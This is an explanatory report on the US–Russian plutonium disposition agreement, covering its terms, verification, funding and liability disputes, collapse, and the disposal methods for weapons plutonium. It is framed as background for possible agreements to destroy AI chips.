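# The Collapse of the US–Russian Plutonium Disposition Agreement and What It Implies for Agreed Destruction of AI Chips

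## Why two nuclear rivals had plutonium to get rid of

The United States and Russia signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement (PMDA) in 2000. Each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium that it had made for nuclear weapons and no longer needed. "Disposition" means putting weapons plutonium into a form that would be hard, slow and visible to turn back into weapons. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, and four years later neither country had begun disposal (von Hippel and Takubo 2020, *Global Stocks of Separated Plutonium*). In October 2025 Russia's president signed a law ending the country's participation, according to *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear analysts.

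A ban on making more AI chips would leave existing chips with their owners, who could go on using them to train AI systems for years. People who think about limits on chips therefore look at deals to put existing stocks out of use. The US–Russian plutonium agreement, which failed, is one of the few cases in which two rivals promised to do this.

### Isotopes and grades

Plutonium is a heavy metal made in nuclear reactors; only traces of it occur naturally. When an atom of uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. (Isotopes are variants of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons. The number after the name is the total of protons and neutrons.) Weapon designers want plutonium-239, but if the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240, which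 they would rather avoid. The quality of the plutonium therefore depends largely on how long the fuel stays in. Von Hippel and Takubo estimate that to get weapons-grade plutonium from an ordinary power reactor, an operator would have to remove the fuel after about nine months instead of the typical four and a half years. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

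The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) classifies the American stock by its share of plutonium-240: weapons-grade is below 7 percent, fuel-grade is from 7 to just under 19 percent, and reactor-grade is 19 percent or more. The PMDA's negotiators chose a slightly looser limit for weapons-grade. *Disposition of Excess Russian Weapon HEU and Plutonium* (Diakov, 2012) gives it as a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of no more than 0.1, or roughly 9 percent plutonium-240.

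None of these lines separates dangerous plutonium from safe plutonium. The heavier isotopes give off stray neutrons, heat and radiation, which complicate a weapon's design. But a competent builder could still get a reliable kiloton-range yield from reactor-grade material, according to Diakov. Specialists regard only plutonium-238 as unusable for weapons, and it exists only in small quantities.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than highly enriched uranium (HEU), the other main bomb material. Mixing HEU with enough uranium-238 turns it into ordinary reactor fuel, which utilities will buy. Plutonium can't be diluted this way because no harmless plutonium isotope is available in sufficient supply. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science, also found that plutonium fuel cost more than uranium fuel in the reactors of the day, even if the plutonium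 was free, because the material is toxic and needs guarding at every step.

Plutonium also decays too slowly for waiting to get rid of it. According to U.S. Department of Energy records, the United States produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes between 1944 and 2009. Wartime use and nuclear tests consumed 3.4 tonnes of that, and radioactive decay removed half a tonne over those sixty-five years. Practically all the plutonium that went into a warhead is therefore still there when technicians dismantle it. The owner can store it under guard more or less forever, or pay to change its form.

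### How much each side had

Both countries built far more nuclear weapons than they kept. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2021) estimates that the United States built 70,000 weapons and has since discarded roughly 80 percent of its arsenal.

According to official figures, the US government held 99.5 tonnes of plutonium in September 1994, 85.0 of them weapons-grade. On 1 March 1995 President Clinton withdrew 200 tonnes of bomb material from the stockpile, including 38.2 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. More than half of that plutonium was at the Pantex plant in Texas or in weapons awaiting dismantlement. The Bush administration added 9 tonnes in 2007, which brought the weapons-grade surplus to 47.2 tonnes. Allender, Koenig and Davies, who worked for contractors at the government's Savannah River Site, give a total surplus of 61.5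 tonnes, which includes lower grades.

Russia has never published its total, but Diakov, a Moscow arms control specialist, cites an estimate of 127 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium at the end of 2011, give or take 8. President Yeltsin said in the 1990s that up to 50 tonnes were surplus. Von Hippel and Takubo count 40 tonnes, made up of 25 from surplus weapons and 15 that Russian reactors went on producing after the two governments agreed in 1994 to stop making plutonium for weapons. Russia's 34 tonnes under the PMDA consist of the 25 tonnes from weapons and 9 of the 15 tonnes produced later.

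IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) has the most recent estimates of the plutonium that remains in weapons or available for them. The percentages in the table are simple division.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade plutonium, total | 85.0 t (1994, official) | 127 ± 8 t (2011, estimate) |
| Weapons-grade plutonium declared surplus | 47.2 t | 40 t, or "up to" 50 t |
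| Covered by the PMDA | 34 t | 34 t |
| PMDA share of the total | 40% | 27% |
| In or available for weapons, start of 2025 | 38.4 t | about 88 t |

The equal tonnages were therefore a larger share of the US stock than of the Russian one. Had both sides carried out the agreement in full, Russia would still have held more than twice as much weapons plutonium as the United States, and each would have held enough for thousands of warheads. Diakov concludes that a disposal program does little to make arms cuts irreversible if it leaves enough material to rebuild an arsenal quickly, and that getting rid of a quarter or a third of a stock vulnerable to theft does little to reduce that risk.

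Officials preferred to describe the quantity as a number of weapons. The State Department, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Sign Plutonium Disposition Pact*, said the combined 68 tonnes was enough for about 17,000 weapons, and President Obama used the same number (Clements, Lyman and von Hippel, 2013). That figure is based on 4 kilograms of plutonium per weapon, which is reasonable, but other values are also in use. Von Hippel and Takubo calculate that American warheads up to the mid-1960s contained about 3 kilograms on average, and at that rate 68 tonnes would make more than 22,000 weapons. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear security, uses 8 kilograms, which gives 8,500.

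### Theft and reuse

American and Russian officials had different concerns about the surplus plutonium. The Americans knew that Russia would keep about 90 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium under any agreement, so they thought it implausible that Russia would use its declared surplus for new warheads. They wanted to keep the material from non-state groups, von Hippel and Takubo write. Throughout the 1990s, Russian negotiators objected to plans to bury American plutonium directly because they feared the United States could dig it up and make warheads from it again. They insisted that it first be irradiated in a reactor to make its isotopic mix less suitable for weapons.

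Conditions in the Russian nuclear complex gave the Americans reason to worry. After the Soviet collapse, guards at weapons sites went unpaid for months at a time, according to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a case study from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It describes Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch research plant outside Moscow, where he weighed and handed out highly enriched uranium. Over five months in 1992, he stole about 1.5 kilograms of it. Two years later, German police posing as buyers intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says it is believed to have come from a Russian reactor research institute. A week after the seizure, The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites* reported that workers in the closed nuclear cities had gone four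 months without pay and that the Nuclear Power Ministry could no longer keep track of the country's plutonium.

Still, the known thefts were less serious than the alarm suggested. Smirnov took uranium rather than plutonium. The Munich parcel held about a tenth of the plutonium that the 17,000-weapon estimate assumes for each bomb, and the buyers were police officers. Russia's Interior Ministry told reporters that it had detected 27 thefts of radioactive material in 1993, 16 in 1994 and 9 in the first nine months of 1995, none of them involving weapons-grade plutonium (The Moscow Times, *Ministry Says Low-Grade Nuclear Thefts Up*, 1995). But the ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, and if the state had lost track of some of its plutonium, nobody could have reliably counted what was missing.

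### The Academy study and the spent fuel standard

In 1992 General Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, asked the National Academy of Sciences what to do with surplus weapons plutonium. The Academy's arms control committee answered in two volumes, published in January 1994 and July 1995. A later Academy panel restated and clarified the committee's findings in *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*.

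The committee called the surplus "a clear and present danger" and named three risks. The owner might put the material back into weapons, or somebody might steal it. And if the two powers kept plutonium in directly usable form, other governments could suspect them of keeping the option to reverse their arms cuts, which would damage arms control even if nobody ever rebuilt a warhead. Storage alone, however secure, would not remove that suspicion.

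The committee set two tests for possible remedies. Until disposition, the owners should guard and account for separated plutonium as strictly as they do for complete nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the plutonium should be about as hard to acquire, process and use in a weapon as the plutonium in ordinary used reactor fuel. The committee called this second test the spent fuel standard.

Spent fuel is a sensible standard for two reasons. First, it is bulky and intensely radioactive, so it is hard to steal and its plutonium is hard to extract. Second, it is plentiful. The National Academy of Sciences panel expected the world to hold more than 1,000 tonnes of civilian plutonium in spent fuel during the decades when disposition would take place. Making 68 tonnes of former weapons plutonium much harder to reach than that would add little security, because a would-be bomb maker could use the civilian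 plutonium instead. The panel therefore described the standard as a ceiling as well as a floor, and warned that delay in pursuit of something stricter would itself add to the danger.

The standard applies only to the physical properties of the final product, so vaults, alarms and guards do not count toward it. If they did, the panel pointed out, a bare plutonium core in a strong enough vault would pass. Guards also do nothing to stop the state that employs them, which is the party a rival worries about most. But the panel did not claim that the standard was sufficient. The radiation that protects spent fuel fades over the decades (the committee took fuel 20 to 30 years old as its reference), and material that meets the standard still needs guarding.

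The committee required only a rough match with used fuel, which led to a dispute. It compared a used fuel assembly of 660 kilograms with a 2,200-kilogram log of glass containing weapons plutonium and radioactive waste. The log would be over three times as heavy but give off about a third of the radiation, and its plutonium would still be weapons-grade. The committee passed both, because a bomb maker could use either kind of plutonium. Some critics doubted that any form that kept the isotopic mix of weapons plutonium should pass, a position close to Russia's.

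### From declarations to a signature

The committee also judged that the two stockpiles were politically linked, since Russia would agree to reduce and open up its stocks only if the United States took comparable steps. Over the next six years, the two presidents followed that pattern by matching each other's declarations. Clinton's declaration of 200 tonnes in March 1995 was followed by a similar one in September 1997, when Yeltsin told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Russia would gradually remove up to 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and up to 50 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programs. Between the two declarations, leaders at a Moscow summit in April 1996 called for an expert meeting, which took place in Paris that October. The experts settled on two methods as the least troublesome, burning the plutonium as reactor fuel or locking it up with high-level waste.

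In July 1998 Vice President Gore and Prime Minister Kiriyenko concluded a five-year agreement on joint research, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia Nuclear Management Agreements* (1998). The agreement defines the management of plutonium as its transformation into spent fuel "or other forms equally unusable for nuclear weapons", which is in substance the Academy's standard.

Clinton and Yeltsin met in Moscow in September 1998 and pledged to remove about 50 tonnes of plutonium each from their weapons programs. They planned to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year, according to the White House's *Plutonium Disposition Statement* (1998). The two countries did not reach one until June 2000, when Vladimir Putin was president, and it firmly committed each side to only 34 tonnes, with room to add more later. Russia signed in Moscow on 29 August 2000, and Gore signed in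 Washington on 1 September, according to his office's announcement in Washington File's *Gore Signs U.S.-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement* (2000). Neither country yet had the industrial plants needed for the work. Congress had appropriated $200 million to help Russia, and the two governments were asking the other members of the G-8 group of large economies to help arrange more financing for the Russian program.

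## What each side promised, and how it was to be checked

The two governments changed the PMDA twice before either had disposed of any plutonium. A 2006 protocol settled who would bear the cost of accidents. A second, which Secretary of State Clinton and Foreign Minister Lavrov signed on 13 April 2010, rewrote most of the rest. The table compares the original text, from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 11-713.1* (2000), with the terms after the 2010 *Protocol to the Agreement*. The BN-600 and BN-800 in the table are Russian fast reactors, which use faster neutrons than ordinary "light-water" power reactors.

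| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | At least 34 t each | Unchanged |
| American method | 25.57 t as reactor fuel, 8.43 t immobilized with radioactive waste | 34 t as fuel in light-water reactors |
| Russian method | 34 t as fuel, in light-water reactors, the BN-600 and a small research reactor | 34 t as fuel in the BN-600 and BN-800 |
| Minimum rate | 2 t a year | 1.3 t a year |
| Target for starting | End of 2007 | 2018 |
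| American aid to Russia | Up to $200 million | Up to $400 million |
| Aid from other countries | Neither side had to build without it | Russia's program no longer depended on it |
| Inspections begin | At the first plant to process the plutonium | At the entrance of the fuel plant |
| Inspection procedures due | December 2002 | "As soon as possible" |

Each country would have needed 17 years to finish at 2 tonnes a year and 26 years at 1.3 tonnes. At the lower rate, a program that started on time in 2018 would have run until about 2044. The two sides also committed in the original text to a plan for at least doubling the rate, but under the 2010 version each was only expected to speed up "to the extent practicable".

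### What counted as disposal

Each country declared 25 tonnes of plutonium in warhead cores (pits) and clean metal. Russia's other 9 tonnes were oxide powder, while the United States' were a mixture of oxide and impure metal. The United States first planned to immobilize most of this mixture by setting it in glass or ceramic and surrounding it with high-level radioactive waste. In 2010 it dropped this plan and committed all 34 tonnes to mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, made from plutonium oxide and uranium oxide.

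A batch of plutonium counted toward the 34 tonnes only after the other country had confirmed that the used fuel met the criteria in a technical annex. Every fuel assembly needed an identifying mark and had to be radioactive enough to give off at least 1 sievert per hour at a distance of one meter, 30 years after leaving the reactor. Four or five hours of exposure at that rate is often fatal. The radiation requirement was in effect a numerical version of the Academy's spent fuel standard.

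The annex also set a minimum burn-up, a measure of how much of the fuel the reactor has used. For light-water reactors, this was 20,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne of fuel. For the BN-600, the 2000 text required an average of 9 percent of the heavy atoms in each assembly to have split. The 2010 protocol lowered this to 5 percent for each assembly and 6.5 percent for each batch unloaded together.

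### Limits on Russia's reactors and on reprocessing

A fast reactor can produce weapons-grade plutonium as well as burn it. Designers often surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium, in which escaping neutrons make new plutonium. The 2010 protocol required Russia to remove the blanket around the sides of the BN-600 completely before burning any weapons plutonium there, and to run the BN-800 with a breeding ratio below one, so that it made less plutonium than it consumed.

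Neither country could reprocess fuel made from weapons plutonium until it had disposed of its full 34 tonnes. The 2010 protocol extended this ban to most other fuel from the same reactors, because Russia could otherwise have burned old plutonium while separating new. The ban had two main exceptions. Operators could reprocess ordinary uranium fuel and, for research, up to 30 percent of the BN-800's plutonium fuel assemblies, as long as those assemblies contained no former weapons plutonium. Neither exception applied if the reprocessing would build up new separated weapons-grade plutonium.

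At the minimum rate, these bans would have lasted until the 2040s. After that, either country could reprocess the fuel under agreed monitoring and use the plutonium in power reactors, but never in weapons. Russia was therefore postponing the use of its plutonium rather than giving it up. According to Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, Russian experts had always insisted that plutonium was a valuable source of energy and should not be disposed of as waste. In *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?* (2016), he adds that they had never liked the plan to burn it in light-water reactors.

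In a joint statement attached to the agreement, both governments reaffirmed their intention not to make weapons-grade plutonium for weapons again, reasoning that it made little sense to spend heavily on disposal if either was still adding to its stock. Each promised only that, if it changed its mind, it would consult the other first.

### Changing the method

Under Article III, each country had to irradiate its plutonium in reactors or use "any other methods that may be agreed by the Parties in writing". The article did not limit what the other method could be, but a government needed the other's written consent to use it. The other government had no duty to agree, even given a strong technical case that the method worked equally well, and no deadline for answering.

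The agreement provided for a Joint Consultative Commission to settle questions of interpretation, and either side could call a meeting within 21 days. But the commission decided by consensus, so each side had a veto there too.

Smaller changes were much easier. A country that wanted to use a different plant or reactor had to give 90 days' notice, present a detailed plan and pay back any money the other side had put into the abandoned facility. A reactor of a type not on the agreed list also needed the commission's written approval. The negotiators evidently expected the industrial plans to change and allowed for it, but they made no similar allowance for a change of method.

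To use a new method, the two governments would have needed to agree in writing on new technical criteria and an amended list of methods, in addition to a letter of consent. After 2010 the technical annex contained criteria only for used reactor fuel, and another annex listed "irradiation" as the method for every tonne on both sides.

The United States weakened its own position in 2010 by giving up the right to immobilize plutonium without asking Russia for anything further. Immobilization was the only alternative to reactor fuel that Russia had already accepted. When the United States wanted to dilute and bury the plutonium instead six years later, it needed Russia's signature. Russia had also needed an American signature for a change it wanted, and Podvig points out that the 2010 protocol accommodated its request to use fast reactors. But that protocol gave both sides terms they wanted,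 while only the United States was asking for a change in 2016.

### Who would pay

The Russian program depended on foreign money from the start. Of the $200 million the United States offered in 2000, up to $70 million was for designing industrial plants and up to $130 million for building them. The two governments planned to reach a further agreement with other donor countries within a year of the PMDA's entry into force. Until they did, neither had to build or run a disposal plant. If donors later stopped paying and Russia could not keep to its schedule as a result, it could suspend the affected work, and the United States could then suspend its own work in proportion.

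The 2010 protocol replaced these terms. The U.S. Department of State's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) sets out how the United States would provide up to $400 million. Up to $300 million was for development and construction, but not for building the BN-800. Russia would receive at least $100 million as it disposed of the material, at a fixed rate of roughly $2.6 million per tonne, which gave it a reason to finish. Russia accepted that its program would not depend on money from any other donor.

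Russia's commitments still depended on American aid. If the United States stopped paying and did not resume within 90 days, Russia could "suspend, modify or terminate" its activities as it saw fit. It could also lift the limits on the BN-600 blanket and the BN-800's breeding ratio. The new text dropped the United States' right to cut back in proportion.

Both versions also made each country's activities "subject to the availability of appropriated funds". Congress could therefore stop the American program by not funding it. The negotiators wrote detailed rules for what would happen if Washington stopped funding the Russian program, but none for what would happen if it stopped funding its own, which turned out to be the more serious problem. By 2016, Podvig writes, Russia no longer needed the American money, so the threat of losing it gave Washington little influence.

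### Ten years between signature and protocol

The first long delay was over liability for accidents. American staff and companies would be working at Russian nuclear sites, and the United States wanted protection from lawsuits. The 2000 agreement left this for later negotiation. In the meantime, American aid could pay only for design work, and neither country had to build anything.

The United States wanted liability terms like those of the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, under which it had paid to dismantle Soviet weapons since 1992 and Russia had accepted nearly all the liability. Russia preferred the terms of a multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. Bellona, an environmental group, reported that the United States was unlikely to accept this because it had signed that agreement but refused to sign its liability protocol. In 2003 the dispute also stopped existing work.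 Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses* reported that the US government did not renew the 1998 agreement on joint plutonium research because it thought American officials and contractors were not protected well enough from liability.

Russia objected mainly because the earlier wording seemed to protect Americans who caused damage on purpose. Negotiators found a compromise in July 2005, but the Russian bureaucracy took more than a year to approve it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Plutonium Accord*. The two governments signed it on 15 September 2006.

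Under this 2006 *Protocol to the Agreement*, Russia would bring no claims against the US government, its contractors or their staff, and would cover claims by third parties after a nuclear accident on Russian territory. If Russia believed that an individual had caused harm intentionally, it had to notify the United States and consult for up to 90 days. If the two still disagreed, that person lost the protection, but the US government and the employer kept theirs. The exception for deliberate sabotage by an individual was a small point, but it held up the disposal of 68 tonnes of plutonium for years.

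By then Russia had also changed its mind about the method and wanted to burn the plutonium in fast reactors, which the United States was reluctant to pay for, as Podvig noted in *Liability protocol signed* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). Digges (2006), writing for Bellona, suspected that Russia had originally chosen MOX in the hope that the United States would pay for a fuel plant that Russia could later use for its civilian plutonium program. He also warned that a fast reactor could make more plutonium. The 2010 limits on the two reactors addressed that concern.

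The delay weakened support for the program in the United States. In 2006 the House of Representatives cut $320 million from the American fuel plants, although the Senate Appropriations Committee backed full funding. David Hobson, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, argued that Moscow had lost interest in MOX: "The Russians are not coming." Each country could now cite the other's hesitation to justify its own.

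The two governments agreed in 2007 that Russia would still make MOX fuel, but for its fast reactors, and the 2010 protocol confirmed this, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States and Russia sign protocol to plutonium disposition agreement* (2010). The protocol also dropped the planned multilateral agreement because of the missing donors.

### Inspections and the secret isotopes

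Each country had the right to inspect the other's disposal plants, examine records and confirm that used fuel stayed where its owner had declared it. Both also had to arrange for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide, to verify the work. If both agreed in writing, IAEA checks could replace the two countries' own.

American inspectors needed to confirm that Russia's plutonium was weapons-grade, but Russia treated the isotopic mix of its weapons plutonium as a state secret. The agreement offered two ways around this. One was the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an approved result, such as "yes" or "no".

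The other was blending, in which each country could add other plutonium, known as blend stock, up to 12 percent of the mass of its weapons plutonium. If the inspectors did not know what the owner had added, they could measure the mixture exactly without learning the composition of the original. The blend stock did not count toward the 34 tonnes, and the mixture still had to be weapons-grade.

Russia could have disposed of less weapons plutonium than it claimed by adding too much blend stock. Under the 2000 text, inspectors could check the mass of the blend stock on arrival but could learn nothing about its composition. The 2010 protocol replaced this check with limits on the mixture as a whole. Russia's 34 tonnes plus 12 percent blend stock, or 38.08 tonnes in total, could contain no more than 3,000 kilograms of plutonium-240 and 50 kilograms of plutonium-238. The United States planned no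 blending, and the limits for its 34 tonnes were 2,210 and 7 kilograms, respectively.

The Russian limit works out to an average of 7.9 percent plutonium-240. If Russia added too much reactor-grade plutonium, the total would exceed this limit. The test would not detect extra blend stock that was close to weapons-grade, but Russia would then be disposing of material nearly as good for weapons, so the loss would be small.

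A more serious gap was that inspections began late in the process. Under the 2000 text, they could start at the plant that turned weapon parts into oxide. The 2010 protocol ruled out any inspection before the plutonium reached the entrance of a fuel plant, by which point it could have no secret properties. This avoided most of the secrecy problem, but inspectors would never see a warhead or a pit, so they could not confirm for themselves that the plutonium came from weapons. The ban on military use also took effect only when the plutonium arrived at a disposal facility. Tonnes of plutonium waiting in storage, possibly for decades, would therefore be covered by neither the agreement's inspections nor its explicit ban on military use.

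Inspectors could have started earlier, because the United States, Russia and the IAEA had already studied how the agency could monitor plutonium still in classified forms, such as weapon components. Podvig writes that this project, the Trilateral Initiative, had done most of the technical work needed to place such material under IAEA safeguards. In 2016 he urged the United States to offer all 34 tonnes it had pledged to dispose of for IAEA monitoring, to show that its new burial plan was irreversible.

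The detailed inspection procedures were always behind schedule. The 2000 text called for them by December 2002, before Russia began building its industrial plants. The 2010 protocol required them only before those plants began operating. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that negotiators were aiming for "as early as possible next year", meaning 2011. In April 2016 Podvig was still describing IAEA monitoring as a plan, although Russia's fuel plant was running by then and the BN-800 reactor had been supplying the grid since 2015. Negotiators had apparently not finished the procedures when Russia suspended the agreement that October, so the inspection system was never tested in practice.

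### Ending the agreement, and whether it ever began

The agreement was to end when the two governments exchanged notes confirming that each had disposed of its 34 tonnes, or earlier if both agreed in writing. It had no clause allowing one side to withdraw on its own (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement*, 2016). Some duties, including the ban on putting plutonium from a disposal facility back into weapons, were to continue after the agreement ended, but the text provided for this only if it ended in one of those two ways.

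There is also a dispute over whether the agreement ever formally took effect. Both governments agreed to apply it provisionally from signature, and it would enter into force once each had notified the other in writing that its national procedures were complete. Clinton and Lavrov exchanged those notifications in Washington on 13 July 2011, according to the Belfer Center's *Russia in Review* (2011), and the State Department's official treaty series gives that day as the date of entry into force. Interfax, a Russian source, gives the same date in *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025).

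IPFM, however, argues that neither the ratification nor the agreement ever took effect. President Medvedev signed the Russian ratification law on 3 June 2011, and it was to take effect ten days after its official publication, but the government never published it. IPFM also notes that the 2025 law denounces the agreement and its protocols directly, without mentioning the ratification law. This is consistent with IPFM's view but does not prove it, because a parliament can also directly denounce a treaty that is in force.

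The agreement's wording better supports the American date. Entry into force depended on the exchange of notes, and Russia's foreign minister delivered his. Russia was responsible for knowing whether it had properly completed its own legal steps, and under general treaty law a state can't normally use its domestic law to excuse not performing a treaty.

Whether the agreement was in force or only provisionally applied matters partly because it determines how a state can leave. A state that is only applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join, but it needs a recognized legal ground to leave a treaty that is in force and has no exit clause. The Russian government behaved as if it needed such a ground. According to Interfax, the explanatory note to the 2025 law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers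 fundamental changes of circumstances.

Second, the original text did not require either country to build or run disposal plants until a liability agreement was in force. The 2006 protocol was that agreement, and it needed the same kind of formal notification. If the American account is right, the duty to build began in July 2011, almost eleven years after signature. If IPFM is right, neither country was ever obliged to build anything, on a literal reading.

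## How plutonium is disposed of, and how far each method can be undone

At different times the United States planned to burn its plutonium in reactors, to immobilize it beside high-level waste, and to dilute and bury it. All three methods leave plutonium that a state could recover, but they differ in how much work recovery would take and in whether the plutonium would still be weapons-grade.

Plutonium from warheads first has to be turned into an oxide powder. According to the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Energy's Plans for Disposal of Surplus Plutonium* (2020), staff at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico take apart the warheads' plutonium cores, called pits, break the metal into small pieces and heat it until it oxidizes. The Los Alamos line has never made more than 242 kilograms of oxide in a year, and from 2015 to 2017 it made 50, 0 and 100 kilograms. The 34 tonnes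 that the United States agreed to dispose of include 26.2 tonnes of pits, which would take 262 years to convert at 100 kilograms a year. The Energy Department planned to add equipment and more than triple the staff to reach 1,500 kilograms a year by 2032.

### Burning plutonium as fuel

MOX fuel needs very pure plutonium oxide. *Surplus Plutonium Disposition Program* (McAlhany, Shrader and Callahan, 2018), a briefing by Energy Department officials, shows the fuel plant dissolving and purifying plutonium oxide powder before making fuel. Purification removes gallium, which weapon makers alloy with plutonium and which can damage fuel rods. Workers then mix the plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, press it into pellets, bake them and seal them in metal rods. An assembly for a light-water reactor has about 200 rods, each 12 feet long. Light-water reactor fuel contains roughly 5 percent plutonium,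 compared with roughly 20 percent in fuel for a fast reactor such as the BN-800.

The operator runs the fuel in the reactor for several years and then moves it to a cooling pool. The United States planned to use at least four power reactors and to send the used fuel to Yucca Mountain, a repository in Nevada that never opened. Russia planned to use two fast reactors, which would together burn about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia and USA confirm plutonium plan* (2007). At that rate, 34 tonnes would take about 23 years.

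To get the plutonium back, a state would have to reprocess the used fuel. Operators would cut up the assemblies by remote control behind thick shielding, dissolve the pellets in acid and separate the plutonium from the uranium and the highly radioactive waste. Russia already does this with other reactor fuel. The United States has no commercial reprocessing plant, so it would have to build one or adapt a military facility.

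The radiation that makes this work difficult fades over time. After the first few decades, most of it comes from cesium-137, which loses half its activity every 30 years. An assembly that barely met the treaty's requirement of 1 sievert per hour after 30 years would give off about half that after 60 years and an eighth after 120.

### How irradiation changes the isotopes

Irradiation also changes the plutonium itself. When an atom of plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron in a light-water reactor, it splits about two times out of three. Otherwise it becomes plutonium-240. Take 100 atoms of American weapons plutonium, of which about 93 are plutonium-239 and 7 are plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.07. If a fraction *f* of the plutonium-239 has absorbed a neutron, the new ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is roughly

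(7 + 31*f*) / (93 − 93*f*).

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 passes 0.10, the treaty's limit for weapons-grade plutonium, when about 6 percent of the plutonium-239 has absorbed a neutron. At 25 percent the ratio is 0.21, and at 50 percent it is 0.48. The real ratios would be somewhat lower, because some of the plutonium-240 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-241, and the uranium in the fuel produces new plutonium-239.

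For comparison, the plutonium in ordinary used uranium fuel is about 53 percent plutonium-239 and 25 percent plutonium-240, according to *Warheads as source of nuclear fuel* (2013), a blog article. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is therefore about 0.47. But that fuel had a burn-up of 42,000 megawatt-days per tonne, and the treaty required only 20,000 for MOX fuel in light-water reactors.

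Fast reactors change the mix of plutonium isotopes less. When plutonium-239 absorbs a fast neutron, it splits about four times out of five, so less of it becomes plutonium-240. The treaty required that an average of 6 percent of the heavy atoms in a batch of BN-800 fuel be split in normal operation. If all of those were plutonium atoms, the reactor would have split about 30 percent of the plutonium, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 would have risen from about 0.09 to at most 0.28. The uranium in the core also produces new plutonium-239, which would probably keep the ratio below 0.2. The plutonium would then be outside the weapons-grade range, but much closer to it than the plutonium in ordinary used fuel.

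Mixing plutonium with an inert powder or setting it in ceramic does not change the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, because it dilutes both isotopes equally. The two isotopes also behave almost identically in chemical processes, so a plant that separated the plutonium again would recover plutonium with the original ratio. Without a reactor, a state could raise the ratio only by adding plutonium richer in plutonium-240. Mixing American weapons plutonium with an equal mass of plutonium from ordinary used fuel would give a ratio of about 0.2, but would require another 34 tonnes of separated plutonium.

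| Plutonium | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 |
|---|---|
| American 34 t, at the treaty's ceiling for plutonium-240 | 0.07 |
| The same plutonium after dilution or immobilization | 0.07 |
| Russian 34 t plus blend stock, at the treaty's ceiling | 0.09 |
| Treaty limit for weapons-grade | 0.10 |
| Russian plutonium after the BN-800 (rough estimate) | Probably below 0.2, at most 0.28 |
| Plutonium in ordinary used light-water fuel | 0.47 |

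The treaty set no isotopic test for used fuel, so the change in isotopes was a by-product of the burn-up requirement. The National Academies committee expected irradiation to raise the isotopic ratio to "at least 0.1". This is a modest claim, since 0.1 is the upper limit of the weapons-grade range.

Radioactive decay reverses this change over thousands of years. Plutonium-240 has a half-life of about 6,600 years and plutonium-239 one of about 24,000 years, so the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 halves roughly every 9,000 years. Plutonium that left a reactor with a ratio of 0.47 would be weapons-grade again after about 20,000 years.

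### Setting it in ceramic and glass

The American immobilization plan relied on radioactive waste to protect the plutonium. Workers would have baked plutonium oxide into ceramic discs, stacked the discs in cans and fixed the cans inside a tall steel canister. A plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which was already turning high-level waste into glass, would then have poured molten radioactive glass around the cans. The canister would have gone to a deep repository, like used fuel.

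To undo this, a state would have to cut open the canister by remote control, remove the ceramic from the glass, grind it up and dissolve it. This would require much the same shielded facilities as reprocessing, but the recovered plutonium would be weapons-grade. One weakness of the design was that the plutonium was in separate cans, so anyone who broke the glass away from them would also get rid of most of the radiation.

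The method avoided two difficulties of MOX. Ceramic tolerates more impurities than reactor fuel, so the United States chose it for plutonium that would have been hard to purify. The method also didn't require an electricity company to agree to use the product. The Energy Department canceled the program in 2002 for budget reasons. According to the National Academies committee, this left 17 tonnes of surplus plutonium without a disposal plan, although the department later moved about 6.5 tonnes of it to the MOX program. The department never ran the process at full scale, so nobody knows how long it would have taken.

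### Dilute and dispose

Dilution is the simplest of the three methods, and much of it is manual work. At Savannah River, workers open containers of plutonium oxide inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. They sieve the powder and crush any lumps with a mortar and pestle. Then they put 170 grams of oxide, containing about 150 grams of plutonium, into a can that already holds an inert powder. The inert powder's recipe is classified, but the plutonium oxide makes up less than 10 percent of the mixture by weight. A machine tumbles the can to mix the contents. Workers then seal the can in a bag and an outer can, and measure the radiation to check how much plutonium is inside.

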